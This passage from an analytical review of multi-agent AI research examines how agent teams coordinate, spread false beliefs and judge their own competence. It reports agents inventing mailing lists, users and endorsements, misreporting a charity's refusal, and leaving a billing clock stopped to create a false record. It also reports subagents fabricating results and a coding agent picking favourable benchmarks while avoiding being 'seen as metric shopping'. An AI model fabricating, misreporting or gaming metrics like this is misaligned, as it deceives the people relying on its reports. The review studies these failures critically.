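If ρ is 0.4 and messages lose no information, the edge grows by a factor of 1.3. If the lead misreads one vote in ten, γ is 0.8 and the factor falls to 1.04. If it misreads three in twenty, the factor is 0.91, so adding more layers of agents brings accuracy closer to chance.

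The team uses three times as much computation as one agent, not counting messages. It therefore outperforms one agent with triple the budget only if the extra budget multiplies that agent's edge by less than this factor. Liu and colleagues tested the theory only in simulations that share its assumptions, so it is more useful for deciding what to measure than for predicting how a particular team will perform.

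### A search for software vulnerabilities

Searching for security flaws in software is an additive task, because each new flaw counts no matter which agent finds it. In August 2026, Anthropic published a comparison of two ways to organise such a search, both using agents that ran on Claude Mythos Preview. In one, 45 agents looked for flaws in 15 open-source projects, shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings. In the other, agents worked separately, each on a part of the code that Anthropic had assigned.

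| | Coordinated agents | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Flaws per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |

The coordinated agents found three times as many flaws per token as the independent agents, but they could search anywhere, while Anthropic confined the independent agents to core directories. About half of the coordinated agents' findings were outside those directories. Within the core directories, Anthropic judges the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw. Most of the coordinated agents' lead therefore came from their freedom to choose where to search. A single agent could have had the same freedom, and the independent agents could have received a longer list of places to search. Anthropic also reports that the coordinated agents built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of search, but the comparison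 doesn't show how much this added.

The coordinated agents found 12 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, so the methods overlap more than Anthropic suggests when it calls them largely complementary. The nine flaws that the coordinated agents missed are still a good reason to use both methods when missing one would have serious consequences.

The count also depends on who decided what was a flaw. A separate arbiter agent judged whether each of the coordinated agents' findings was new and valid. Anthropic mentions no human or outside check of the arbiter's decisions, and does not say who judged the independent agents' 21 findings. If the arbiter made the same mistakes as the searching agents, some of the 266 may not be real flaws, and if the two sets were judged by different standards, their sizes aren't comparable. Confirmation from the projects' maintainers would be much stronger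 evidence.

The choice of model made a large difference. Coordinated agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 found 41 flaws. The agents in this search didn't depend on one another's work being correct. Anthropic found coordination much harder when agents did depend on each other in this way, as in its experiments with swarms that built a game together.

### An economy of agents

A team's organisation may also improve with practice. John (2026), in *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, describes a system from Harvard's Kempner Institute in which 10 to 17 agents bid virtual money to take the next step in a task. Agents earn money when their actions help complete the task. Those that repeatedly do nothing useful lose money and may drop out.

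A team of agents built on Llama 3.1 solved 15.9% of a set of mathematics problems at first and 57% after adapting on practice problems. A single agent using the same model solved 51.9%. Performance generally fell when the researchers removed parts of the team's market, such as the auction, so the market's rules seem to have helped beyond any effect of the number of agents.

The team's five-point lead over the single agent is harder to interpret. Extra computation could explain it, since the researchers have yet to run their planned comparison of teams and single models on equal computing budgets. The team had also learned from practice problems, so a fair comparison would use a single agent whose instructions had been improved on the same problems. Before practice, the team solved less than a third as many problems as the single agent. Its later success depended on feedback about which actions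 had helped, which may be hard to get when nobody can check the answers.

### Effective organisations and their ethics

The comparisons so far count completed tasks, but a team can also reach a goal by sacrificing something else. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, tested this on 12 tasks in which business success conflicts with ethics. (They first wrote "are" in the title and later softened it to "can be".)

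In ten of the tasks, an AI consultancy had to write a business proposal. The scenarios came from cases in which US federal agencies had taken action against companies. Agents with roles such as research director or cost analyst worked together by email. Language models scored the proposals for business value, using a rubric from consulting competitions, and for ethics, using a rubric based on Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published principles for its models.

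In the other two tasks, a team had to write software, which the researchers scored by running it on new data. One program recommended news articles. Its business measure was views, and its ethical measure was the share of misinformation. The other program decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the researchers measured its average cost and the share of cases it missed.

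The table shows the organisations' scores minus the single agents' scores. Scores range from 0 to 1, and a higher ethics score is better.

| Setting | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.55 | −0.48 | −0.05 |
| News | +0.09 | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis | +0.16 | −0.15 | −0.01 |

In one consultancy task, a bank wanted to earn more from consumer loans. According to Shen and colleagues, a single Opus 4.1 agent refused to target the most profitable borrowers and proposed a financial health programme, scoring 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics. The multi-agent organisation proposed seeking customers in low-income areas and offering them automatic refinancing, and scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

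Refusals like this one explain only about 22% of the ethics gap in the consultancy tasks. Human raters, who did not know which system had written each proposal, also gave the organisations lower ethics scores (0.38 on average, against 0.72) in a sample of 74. The raters were crowdworkers, not ethicists, and they didn't check the business scores.

Shen and colleagues suggest that dividing the work caused much of the problem. Agents with narrow jobs, such as searching the web or projecting revenue, didn't consider the ethics of the whole proposal. When other agents raised concerns, their teammates ignored them and stopped emailing them. In the news task, an agent that had written a balanced method approved another agent's plan to maximise misinformation. As in the hidden-profile experiments, the group's decision did not reflect a consideration that one agent had noticed.

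The effect depends on the model. It almost disappeared with Opus 4.5 in two of the three settings, and Shen and colleagues did not find it with GPT-4.1 or GPT-5-mini. They don't report matching token budgets between teams and single agents, although they allowed single agents more iterations on the software tasks.

### Whether reaching a goal better shows better judgement

The organisations' higher business scores don't show that they understood the situation better. Suppose two groups assess the same 100 hospital patients, of whom 25 have sepsis. Treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one, the same ratio as in the experiment.

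| | Patients treated | Sepsis cases missed | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious group | 40 | 2 | 3.8 |
| Thrifty group | 25 | 7 | 2.75 |

The thrifty group has the better business score, but both groups may have estimated every patient's risk identically. The cautious group might treat anyone with a risk above 20%, and the thrifty one only those above 50%. Their results would then differ because their priorities differ. A group with better judgement would miss fewer cases at the same cost, or spend less without missing more cases.

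The consultancy scores are even weaker evidence, because nobody carried out the proposals. The business rubric has six parts, covering qualities such as innovation, cost savings and value, but none covers legal risk. Countrywide Financial, the lender whose case inspired the loan task, had to pay more than $300 million over discriminatory lending. A proposal that leads to such a penalty may be bad for business as well as unethical. If so, an organisation that ignored the agents who objected would have misjudged how to meet its own goal.

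Even a real business success would be evidence only for the beliefs it depended on. A news program that attracts many views must be good at predicting what people will click on, but it need not be able to tell true articles from false ones.

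## Observation of open agent societies

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the tasks, relayed messages between the agents and usually stopped after a few rounds. Outside the laboratory, agents may run for months, choose whose messages to answer, and deal with real websites and strangers. Observing them can uncover problems that take too long to appear in a short experiment, such as a false note that agents still rely on weeks after one of them wrote it.

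Observers usually don't know the right answers, though, and have no control group. If the shop watched its four server agents for a year, it would learn how they cope with missing logs and interruptions. But nobody would ever find the cause of some failures, and without an identical shop running a single agent for comparison, nobody could tell whether having four made a difference.

### Questions planted on a social network

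Moltbook is a social network, launched in January 2026, where AI agents post and comment and people are only supposed to watch. It has more than two million registered agents, although Science News puts the number of verified agents at around 200,000. Science News also reports that people often told their agents what to post, and that some people wrote posts themselves.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, found a way to observe this society with known answers. (They are not the team that built HiddenBench.) They planted agents that looked like ordinary members and posted tasks, then recorded how other agents responded without steering the discussion. The tasks had three levels of difficulty:

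- Joint reasoning: 2,158 expert questions from Humanity's Last Exam, chosen because no single model could answer them reliably.
- Information synthesis: 103 school mathematics problems, with the question in the post and the necessary facts in separate comments. One post asked for a basketball player's total score, and three comments stated that she had played for four years, played 40 games a year and scored 21 points a game.
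- Basic interaction: 50 counting games, in which a reply only had to give the next number.

The researchers treat each level as a precondition for the harder ones, since agents that don't respond to one another can't combine facts, let alone reason together.

| Task | Posts | Posts with replies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert questions | 2,158 | 35 (1.6%) | At least one right answer on 4 questions |
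| Divided mathematics problems | 103 | 10 (9.7%) | 11 right answers in 17 replies |
| Counting games | 50 | 15 (30%) | 6 right numbers in 17 replies |

The agents rarely built on one another's replies. In the counting games, they left 17 replies across 15 posts, so at most two games received more than one reply. On the expert questions, an AI judge classed 76.5% of the comments as superficial or irrelevant, and many of these praised the post. It classed only 3.6% of the comments as containing correct reasoning.

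Ordinary posts on Moltbook also led to little discussion. Popular posts attracted more agents, but most left one generic reply that nobody answered. Even on the most popular posts, threads averaged no more than 1.5 replies deep. Ming Li, one of the researchers, told Science News that votes and comments do not change how the agents behave.

### The society compared with one model

GPT-5.2 got 7.0% of all 2,158 expert questions right when working alone, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 15.7%. On Moltbook, 0.19% of the questions received at least one correct comment, and the discussion as a whole reached the right answer on 0.14%.

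Most of this enormous gap comes from posts that nobody answered. The society's score is the share of questions that drew comments multiplied by the share of those with a right answer:

1.6% × 11.4% ≈ 0.19%

On the 35 questions that drew comments, the gap was much smaller. At least one comment was right on four of them, and the discussion as a whole was right on three. GPT-5.2 got five right and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got seven. When Li and colleagues later reran the same models on these questions as a baseline for another test, GPT-5.2 got only three. That two-question drop equals its original lead over the discussions, and 35 questions are too few to show whether GPT-5.2 or the discussions did better.

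Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model that the researchers used only in the later test, was clearly ahead, with 15 of the 35 correct. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran with their reasoning turned off, so their scores probably understate what a single agent could have done.

In the later test, the researchers checked whether comments that didn't state an answer still contained useful ideas. They removed the comments that did state one and gave the rest to nine models along with the questions. Three models improved, five got worse and one stayed the same. In total, the models gave three fewer right answers out of 315, so the comments made practically no difference.

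### Whether the agents couldn't reason together or didn't try

Li and colleagues say a group has collective intelligence if it does better than its best member could do alone. Moltbook fails by this definition, as would any group whose members ignored the question. Its agents hardly ever tried to reason together, so its failure is poor evidence about how well agents can do so.

The mathematics problems are the researchers' best evidence that the agents had unused ability. Of the 17 replies, 12 attempted a solution and 11 of those were right. But the agents that replied may have been the ones that found the problems easy, and later replies could have copied earlier ones. The task also required less cooperation than a hidden profile, because the planted agents had already disclosed every fact and one agent could read the thread and do the arithmetic alone.

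The expert discussions provide slightly more evidence of a failure to reason together. In at least one, a comment gave the right answer but the discussion as a whole did not arrive at it. This resembles the laboratory teams that failed to adopt a member's correct answer, but one or two cases can't show how often it happens.

The agents also had little reason to reply, since they had no shared goal and many had instructions from their owners to do something else. Easier tasks drew more replies, which may mean that agents skipped questions they couldn't answer, but the posts differed in other ways too. The low reply rate may be due more to how people had set up these agents than to the underlying models.

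The test does support the researchers' more modest conclusion that a large population is not enough to produce collective intelligence. It also measures whether agents read and respond to each other without being required to. Debate experiments cannot measure this because they give every agent the others' messages and require a response.

### A village with shared goals

The AI Village is much smaller than Moltbook, but its agents have common goals and a group chat, so they interact constantly. AI Digest, a project that tracks what AI systems can do, has run it every weekday since 1 April 2025, according to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*. Each agent has its own computer, internet access and written memory. The organisers usually set a new goal each week, such as raising money for charity or organising an event, and otherwise rarely intervene.

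Kozobarich, an outside field observer of the Village, reports that it has grown from four agents working two hours a day to 27 working eight hours a day. The agents run on models from competing companies, whereas many experiments use copies of one model.

An agent's memory is text it writes for itself. After about 40 actions, such as clicks or messages, the agent writes down what it wants to remember and starts a new session with only those notes and some recent events. When the notes get too long, it summarizes them. Kozobarich observes that after several summaries, the conclusions often remain without the reasoning behind them or the doubts about them. A server agent might first write "the update may be at fault, disk not checked", and a few summaries later have only "the update is at fault".

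If each rewrite has an 80% chance of keeping a warning, the warning has a 33% chance of surviving five rewrites (0.8⁵). By then, other agents may have copied the claim into their own notes, so an agent looking for confirmation may find several records that all come from the same guess.

More records don't necessarily help. Kozobarich found that the agents wrote guides, histories and lists of lessons, then failed to consult them and learned the same lessons again.

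### False beliefs that spread

In June 2025, four agents were organising an event in San Francisco. One of them, OpenAI's o3, referred to a nonexistent mailing list of 93 people and told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* recounts that all four agents then spent four days trying to recover the list's contents, although people repeatedly told them it had never existed.

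The agents also thought that they had lost responses to their sign-up form. In a message reproduced in AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025), an organiser told them that this was false, and that one of them had probably made it up before they all recorded it in memory.

Days of failed searches should have made the agents doubt that the list existed. Suppose an agent is 95% sure that the list exists, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it does. After five independent failed searches, the agent should be only about 37% sure. But if its notes contain only "find the missing list", it will begin the next session as confident as it was before the searches.

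Another false belief came from a charity's refusal. Several Claude agents had built a website to help people see which benefits they could claim. They emailed charities about it, and Heifer International declined. As Tekofsky reports in *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that the charity had declined but had also "validated" the tool. Claude Opus 4.1 had received its own clear refusal, and its memory contained both the refusal and Sonnet's claim, yet it later wrote that Heifer was deploying the tool globally.

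The group was only part of the cause. When the same agents later promoted a puzzle game, they did not start from a colleague's misleading message, but they still invented users and endorsements, often after five to ten emails. An agent working alone can exaggerate in the same way. Working in a group allowed one agent's misreading to override what another had learned firsthand.

### A unanimous vote against an innocent agent

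The organisers knew the right answers for one of the Village's goals. Twelve agents had to write a computer game together, and each secretly rolled a die every day. An agent that rolled a one became a saboteur for the day and tried to slip a reference to an egg into the game. The others could vote to exclude anyone they suspected.

In *Can Agents Fool Each Other?*, Tekofsky describes how DeepSeek-V3.2 suspected that GPT-5, which had been quiet because of technical problems, was a saboteur. DeepSeek-V3.2 turned the irregular spacing in GPT-5's code into the letters E and G and found "EGG" in the result. All the other agents agreed, and the group voted GPT-5 out, although it had never been a saboteur.

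The evidence was almost worthless because a random string of Es and Gs as long as DeepSeek's, 14 letters, contains "EGG" about 90% of the time. The other agents could have checked this but adopted DeepSeek's mistaken accusation instead, so their unanimous vote added no evidence for it.

The group also made the opposite error. Claude Sonnet 4.5 admitted in the chat that it was a saboteur, then denied having said so. Kozobarich recounts that another agent showed the message with its timestamp, but some agents couldn't find it and the group came to doubt its own records. The agent that first noticed the confession apologised for spreading unverified information.

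In other votes, the agents caught four real saboteurs, while two inserted an egg unnoticed. The game shows that a unanimous group can be wrong, but Tekofsky doesn't give a full count of right and wrong accusations, so we can't tell how often this group was wrong.

Groups can also reach a right answer by a poor method. Kozobarich cites an experiment, *Agents of Chaos*, in which two agents correctly rejected an attempt to deceive them. Both relied on the same sign of identity and treated their agreement as a second check. If the attacker had compromised that sign, the agents would probably have agreed on the wrong answer.

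### What corrected the agents

The agents corrected some mistakes quickly when they could compare a claim with something outside their notes. In one example from *The Best Lack All Conviction*, Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned a reader's comment on Opus's blog. Twelve minutes later, Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced that it would answer the comment, as though it were on Sonnet's own blog. Sonnet looked for the comment there, failed to find it and announced the discrepancy within another 13 minutes.

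Testing also ended a longer-held belief. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been convinced for weeks that a hostile adversary was sabotaging its computer. In June 2026 the organisers made helping Gemini the whole group's goal and let the other agents take over its computer on request, according to AI Village's *Saving Gemini*. AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026) recounts that Gemini ran basic network checks that contradicted its theory, and withdrew the theory the same afternoon. Because the other agents' encouragement coincided with the checks, we can't tell whether either alone would have been enough, but the case shows that a group can help a member give up a false belief as well as acquire one.

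Corrections from people worked less reliably. Kozobarich describes agents that searched for an imaginary document and, when the organisers said it did not exist, took this as an attempt to make them doubt their own memories. (This may be another account of the mailing list, although she mentions one day of searching instead of four.) The agents treated their logs of the search as evidence that the document existed. During the saboteur game, an organiser explained that an excluded agent had experienced a real technical fault. The others acknowledged this but let their vote stand, and one recorded that the excluded agent had falsely claimed to have problems.

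In the Heifer case, the organisers eventually told the agents to stop sending unsolicited emails, and later required approval before agents contacted anyone. These restrictions protected the recipients but didn't correct the agents' beliefs about the charity.

### How much the cases can prove

Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, calls the Village's events "existence proofs" rather than controlled measurements. They show that a false claim can spread through a group and survive correction, but not how often this happens. The Village also has only one long-running copy of most models, so observers can't tell whether an agent's behaviour comes from its model or from the contents of its memory.

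Selective reporting makes it even harder to judge how common false claims are. An article is less likely to mention an agent that checks a colleague's claim than four agents searching for a list that didn't exist. Binksmith acknowledges that the organisers overlook much of what happens. The organisers have released over a year of transcripts to researchers, who could count false claims and measure how long each one lasted.

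The organisers removed o3 after it repeatedly spread invented information, and Tekofsky reports that by the end of 2025 GPT-5.2 had not shown the same failings. Kozobarich expects better models to make fewer individual mistakes but doubts that this will be enough, because many failures arise when agents work together. The saboteur game, in which newer models joined a baseless unanimous vote, gives some support to her doubt.

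When the organisers had agents compete to win as many computer games as possible, agents announced which games they were beating, and others copied them and scored higher. In repeat runs without a group chat, agents stayed with whichever game they had tried first. Sharing information therefore seems to have helped, in a setting where agents could test each other's suggestions. A single agent was typically about as effective as the whole Village on the few Village goals that the organisers gave to both.

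## Internal metrics and externally validated outcomes as evidence of competence

The AI Village's agents often judged their progress by what they and their colleagues had written down. Most teams do the same, because they produce records every day, while outside proof may take months or never come. A record is stronger evidence the more it would have differed if the work had been wrong.

Suppose the server agents diagnose 60% of failures correctly. They mark an incident as closed in 95% of the cases they got right and 90% of those they got wrong. The diagnosis of a closed incident then has a 61% chance of being right, compared with 60% for all incidents. If a technician's bench test confirmed 95% of right diagnoses and 10% of wrong ones, a confirmed diagnosis would have a 93% chance of being right.

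### What groups report about themselves

| Internal metric | It follows the truth if | It also rises if |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Members work separately and make different mistakes | Members copy one another or share a bias |
| Tasks closed | Agents can close a task only after a check of the result | Agents choose easy tasks or stop early |
| Reviews passed | Reviewers can find faults that the author missed | Reviewers are lenient or miss the same faults |
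| Self-assigned scores | The scorer's past scores matched known outcomes on similar work | Authors learn what the scorer likes |

Counts of activity are even weaker evidence of competence. In one experiment, Anthropic had agents manage jobs for a system with limited capacity. Each agent repeatedly asked the system to accept its own jobs, and in one run the agents made 2.4 million requests while the system accepted 117 jobs.

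An accurate measurement can also mislead if the agents choose what to measure. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. In several runs with Claude Mythos 5, the agents settled the conflict with a contest over which version performed best. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral to the others but favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping".

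### Procedures that take the place of results

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described similar problems in human organisations. They argued that organisations adopt many formal procedures because outsiders expect them, whether or not the procedures improve the work. To keep the procedures from conflicting with daily work, organisations separate the two and avoid inspecting results too closely. A hospital, for instance, may count the patients it treats rather than the patients it cures.

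A developer can create this kind of formal structure with little effort by giving each agent a title, such as chief executive or compliance officer, and a paragraph of instructions. The team will then look like a well-run company even if the compliance officer never finds a fault.

Barbara Levitt and James March described in 1988 how organisations learn the wrong lessons from success. In superstitious learning, people confidently credit a good result to something that didn't cause it. In a competency trap, a group does well enough with an inferior method that it never practises a better one. Suppose the server agents fix 70% of failures with their usual method. Another method would fix 90% once they had refined their instructions for it, but only 50% at first. After ten trials of the new method, their records would probably favour the old one.

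Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, apply organisation theory to AI agents. They call an organising principle constructive if it improves a system's average performance on a chosen metric. By this definition, a rule that only makes agents close more tasks is constructive if the metric is the number of tasks closed. For coding agents, Xian and colleagues suggest giving the largest reward when the whole program runs, and little or no reward for individual steps.

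### Merged code and bad games

Anthropic's game-building experiment shows how far a group's own metric can improve without a good result. Swarms of 10 to 80 agents each had 12 hours to make a text-based fantasy game that people could play on the web. Anthropic tried five Claude models and three sets of instructions. One set only told the agents to form teams, another specified the teams, and the third put a chief executive in charge.

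Programmers propose changes to shared code in pull requests and merge the ones they accept. In the swarms of 80, agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests, respectively, but merged few of them because the changes often conflicted and the agents abandoned their requests. Agents running newer models merged most of theirs.

The newer models reached their merge rates in different ways. With Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, the typical agent wrote nearly all the code in its own files, so it seldom conflicted with other agents. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked considerably on one another's files and still merged most of their changes. The merge rate alone could not show whether agents were cooperating or avoiding one another.

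The games were bad with every model and every set of instructions. They ran at speeds people couldn't follow, their interfaces were baffling, and they were very hard to learn. Anthropic attributes this to the models' poor taste in games. Since it doesn't report scores for the games, we can't tell whether games with more merged code were slightly better.

A low merge rate is still good evidence of trouble, because a swarm that abandons most of its changes has wasted most of its work. A high rate, however, shows only that the changes fit together.

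### A company with a stopped clock

In a simulated company, agents left a false record that an auditor would probably have accepted. *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations*, on the blog Strange Loop Canon, describes the experiment. The blog's author, Krishnan, ran it in a software model of a business with its own email, work orders and billing system. Five agents had separate roles in operations, finance, customer service, engineering and risk. An important customer suffered an outage, and the company had to open a review and a credit if the outage lasted beyond an agreed limit. A clock in the billing system timed the outage.

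The evidence arrived gradually. The finance agent wrote a note that mentioned the timing of a software release but not the decision to hold back an approval. The engineering agent relied on that note and also left out the decision, and the operations agent then updated the work order from engineering's version. In about the fifth round, all five agents received decisive evidence of what had happened. They wrote five more reports but left the clock stopped, although the outage had passed the limit.

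A single agent given the same scenario and random seeds did not make this mistake. Krishnan concludes that the agents are aligned individually and go wrong only together. That may be right, but he doesn't say how many runs he made. A single agent also doesn't have to work from other agents' summaries or decide which agent should correct the clock, so the comparison can't show which of these differences mattered.

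Krishnan also lists scenarios in which the agents did not go wrong:

- When the test looked like an invitation to lie about the cause, they stayed cautious.
- When the evidence that the incident was serious was easy to see, they kept its high severity rating.
- When an early scenario made the correct use of the clock obvious, they used it correctly.
- When prompts told them to read carefully and revise stale explanations, they tended to follow that advice.
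- When everyone could see the same lasting memo, they behaved like a group editing one note.

He changed the set-up until the problem appeared, so the experiment shows that it can happen but not how often it would in a real company. The scenarios where it did not appear may be more useful to developers, since a shared memo and an instruction to revise old explanations are both easy to try.

The agents' written reasons also contradicted the state they left the clock in. A program that compared the two could have raised an alarm without outside evidence.

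### Choosing the best output by an imperfect score

Groups also use internal scores to choose what to deliver. Suppose agents write 100 reports, a reviewer scores them, and the group submits the one with the highest score. Measure both score and quality in standard deviations from their averages, and let *r* be the correlation between them. If the two follow a joint normal distribution, a report with score *s* has an expected quality of *rs*. The highest of 100 scores is 2.5 on average, so with a correlation of 0.3 the expected quality of the winner is

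0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75

The winning report scores 2.5 standard deviations above average on the group's internal metric, but its true quality is on average only 0.75 above. A report of that quality is better than about 77% of the others, so selecting by the metric does help. Still, the winning report will be worse than average more than one time in five.

| Correlation with quality | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
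|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| 0.6 | 0.92 | 1.50 | 1.94 |
| *Rise in the score itself* | *1.54* | *2.51* | *3.24* |

Writing 1,000 reports instead of 100 raises the winning report's score by 0.7 but its quality by only 0.2. Increasing the correlation between score and quality from 0.3 to 0.6 doubles the gain in quality without any extra reports. The real gain may be smaller than the formula predicts, because some reports get extreme scores by exploiting a weakness in the reviewer.

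### Reviewers built on the author's model

Developers who can't observe quality directly often check whether their reviewers agree. If the reviewers all run on one model, this check overstates the correlation between their scores and quality. Suppose the variance in each reviewer's scores comes from three independent sources, with 9% from quality, 55% from a taste shared by all copies of the model, and 36% from random variation. The correlation between score and quality is √0.09, or 0.3, but the correlation between two reviewers' scores is 0.64. A developer who assumes that reviewers agree only because they recognise quality will estimate the correlation with quality as √0.64, or 0.8. She will expect the report that a reviewer scores highest out of 100 to be 2.0 standard deviations above average in quality, when on average it will be 0.75 above.

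However many of these reviewers she averages, their shared taste keeps the correlation with quality below √(9 ÷ 64), or about 0.38.

The problem is worse when the author is built on the same model as the reviewer, because the author shares the reviewer's taste and has probably already corrected the faults the reviewer can recognise. A reviewer that is good at finding mistakes in other authors' reports may therefore miss most of those left in this one. If the author then revises the report to please the reviewer, the score will rise even where the report hasn't improved.

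*ScientistTwo* (2026) presents a system that writes research papers and tests it on 107 problems from machine-learning conferences. An AI reviewer called ScholarPeer helps refine the drafts and also scores the finished papers. To guard against this overlap, a second AI reviewer, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which played no part in development, scores the papers too. Its scores are better evidence, although the two reviewers may share some biases.

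A biased reviewer can be good enough for comparing systems. In *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation Agents for Autonomous Scientific Discovery in Astrophysics* (2025), a Gemini model scored systems 5 to 15 percentage points higher than human graders did (81.9% versus 73.3% for one system), but it ranked them in the same order. This was an easy test of ranking, because the humans scored some systems below 20% and others above 70%. It doesn't show that the model could tell which of two similar systems was better.

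### Two papers graded by people who knew the answers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' reviews of their own research with the judgement of experts. The researchers took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, one on the personas that language models adopt and one on detecting when new data differ from the data a model expects. A lead agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use and access to powerful processors to answer each question and write a paper. It could delegate work to subagents and send drafts to a reviewing subagent and three external AI review tools.

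The original authors then graded the two papers as conference reviewers would. They scored one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had run hundreds of experiments without help, but they drew broad negative conclusions from small or artificial datasets.

The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. It was too generous, though, mostly returning "Weak Reject" for papers that the experts rejected outright. It found many of the same faults as the experts, but listed them among numerous minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the research. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its reviewer rejected the paper again.

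Both agents also gave too much weight to the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, the most lenient of the external tools, which recommended accepting early drafts. *ScientistTwo* uses this tool as its independent judge to compare systems. Leniency matters less for that purpose than for deciding whether a paper is good enough to publish.

Kirgis and colleagues say they can't tell how well the AI reviewers recognise quality, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have been right both times. Checks on specific facts worked better. The researchers found five cases in which subagents invented or misreported results, and the lead agent, which was told to double-check their work, caught all five.

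The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approaches. Some of the researchers are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself in a runaway process. However, the grades were not close to the borderline, and a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had most of the same failings.

The difference between expert judgement and AI judgement matters for companies' claims about automating their own research. According to Kirgis and colleagues, Anthropic has cited Claude's rising success in open-ended coding sessions, as judged by a language model, as evidence of self-improvement. Anthropic's automation index has a similar weakness. In September 2026 the company reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, and noted that its own models had made the ratings.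 If those models always overrate Claude's role by the same proportion, the 26% is too high but the growth is real. If they overrate it more as Claude's work becomes more polished, the growth is exaggerated too. Researchers could test for this by having engineers rate a random sample of the same work from each month.

### A ranking tested against known answers

An internal metric deserves more trust if researchers have compared it with outcomes. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for Google's Co-Scientist, a team of agents that proposes scientific hypotheses. Some agents generate and criticise hypotheses. Another runs a tournament that compares hypotheses in pairs, sometimes through a simulated debate. Each hypothesis has an Elo rating, as chess players do, which rises more after a win against a highly rated hypothesis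 than against a low-rated one. A further agent refines the leading hypotheses, and the tournament continues.

Across 203 research goals, the highest ratings among Co-Scientist's hypotheses rose steadily as the system spent more time. On its own, this might mean only that the hypotheses became better at winning the system's debates. Gottweis and colleagues therefore tested Co-Scientist on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions with known answers. Answers with higher ratings were more often correct, and the top-rated answer was correct on 78.4% of questions. They also measured how often the underlying model answered the same questions correctly, because high ratings might have reflected easy questions rather than good answers.

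This is good evidence that the ratings contain information about truth, at least on questions with settled answers. Individual reviews contain much less. In a harder test, the agents had to rediscover hypotheses from recent biology papers. The correlation between review scores and quality was 0.10, or 0.23 when another agent gave the reviewer guidance based on earlier reviews. Choosing the best of 100 ideas by a single review would therefore improve quality by about 0.25 standard deviations without the guidance, or 0.57 with it. The tournament combines many comparisons, so it probably does better.

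Access to a search tool improved the reviewing agent's judgement of novelty. Its average score for ideas that were already in print fell from 6.14 (very likely novel) without search to 2.38 (a trivial change to existing work) with it.

The human evaluation supports Co-Scientist less strongly than Gottweis and colleagues suggest. Biomedical experts ranked the outputs of Co-Scientist and three single models on 11 research goals, without knowing which system produced which. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, at 2.36, but four equally good systems would each average 2.5, and with only 11 goals, chance could easily produce a difference of 0.14. Co-Scientist's lead was large in its own ratings, however, and four AI judges all preferred it.

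### From the ranking to the laboratory

Google's researchers also had some of the ideas tested in the laboratory. They asked Co-Scientist for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and gave its top 30 suggestions to oncologists, who chose five to test. Three of the five inhibited leukaemia cells. Co-Scientist then proposed drugs that nobody had tested against the disease, and experts chose three. One of these, KIRA6, worked well on one type of leukaemia cell, at about an eighteenth of the dose that affected a comparison line of non-leukaemia cells. But two other types of leukaemia cell needed higher doses than the comparison cells did.

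In another project, Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis about how certain genetic elements spread between bacteria matched a discovery that researchers had made but not yet published, so the system could not have copied it from the literature. But this is only one case, and the researchers already knew the question was fruitful.

The laboratory results show that Co-Scientist and the experts together found some drugs that work on cells. They don't show whether the ranking was accurate, because nobody tested low-ranked drugs for comparison. They also don't show how much Co-Scientist contributed, because nobody tested drugs that the oncologists would have chosen without it.

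Even a weak ranking can be very useful before a laboratory test. Suppose a laboratory can test only three of 100 ideas, the test reveals their quality exactly, and an internal score has a correlation of 0.3 with quality. Choosing the idea with the highest score, without testing, gains 0.75 standard deviations in quality. Testing three ideas at random and keeping the best gains about 0.85, while testing the three with the highest scores and keeping the best gains about 1.5. The internal score is most valuable when the group uses it to choose which ideas to test, then judges those ideas by the test results.

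### Reviewers with different information

A group can also make its reviews more informative by giving reviewers different evidence. *Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) describes a document-writing system in which a Composer agent drafts the text, a Corroborator compares it with the sources, and a Critic judges the argument without seeing the sources. The software enforces this separation, so the Critic can't look at them even if another agent tells it to.

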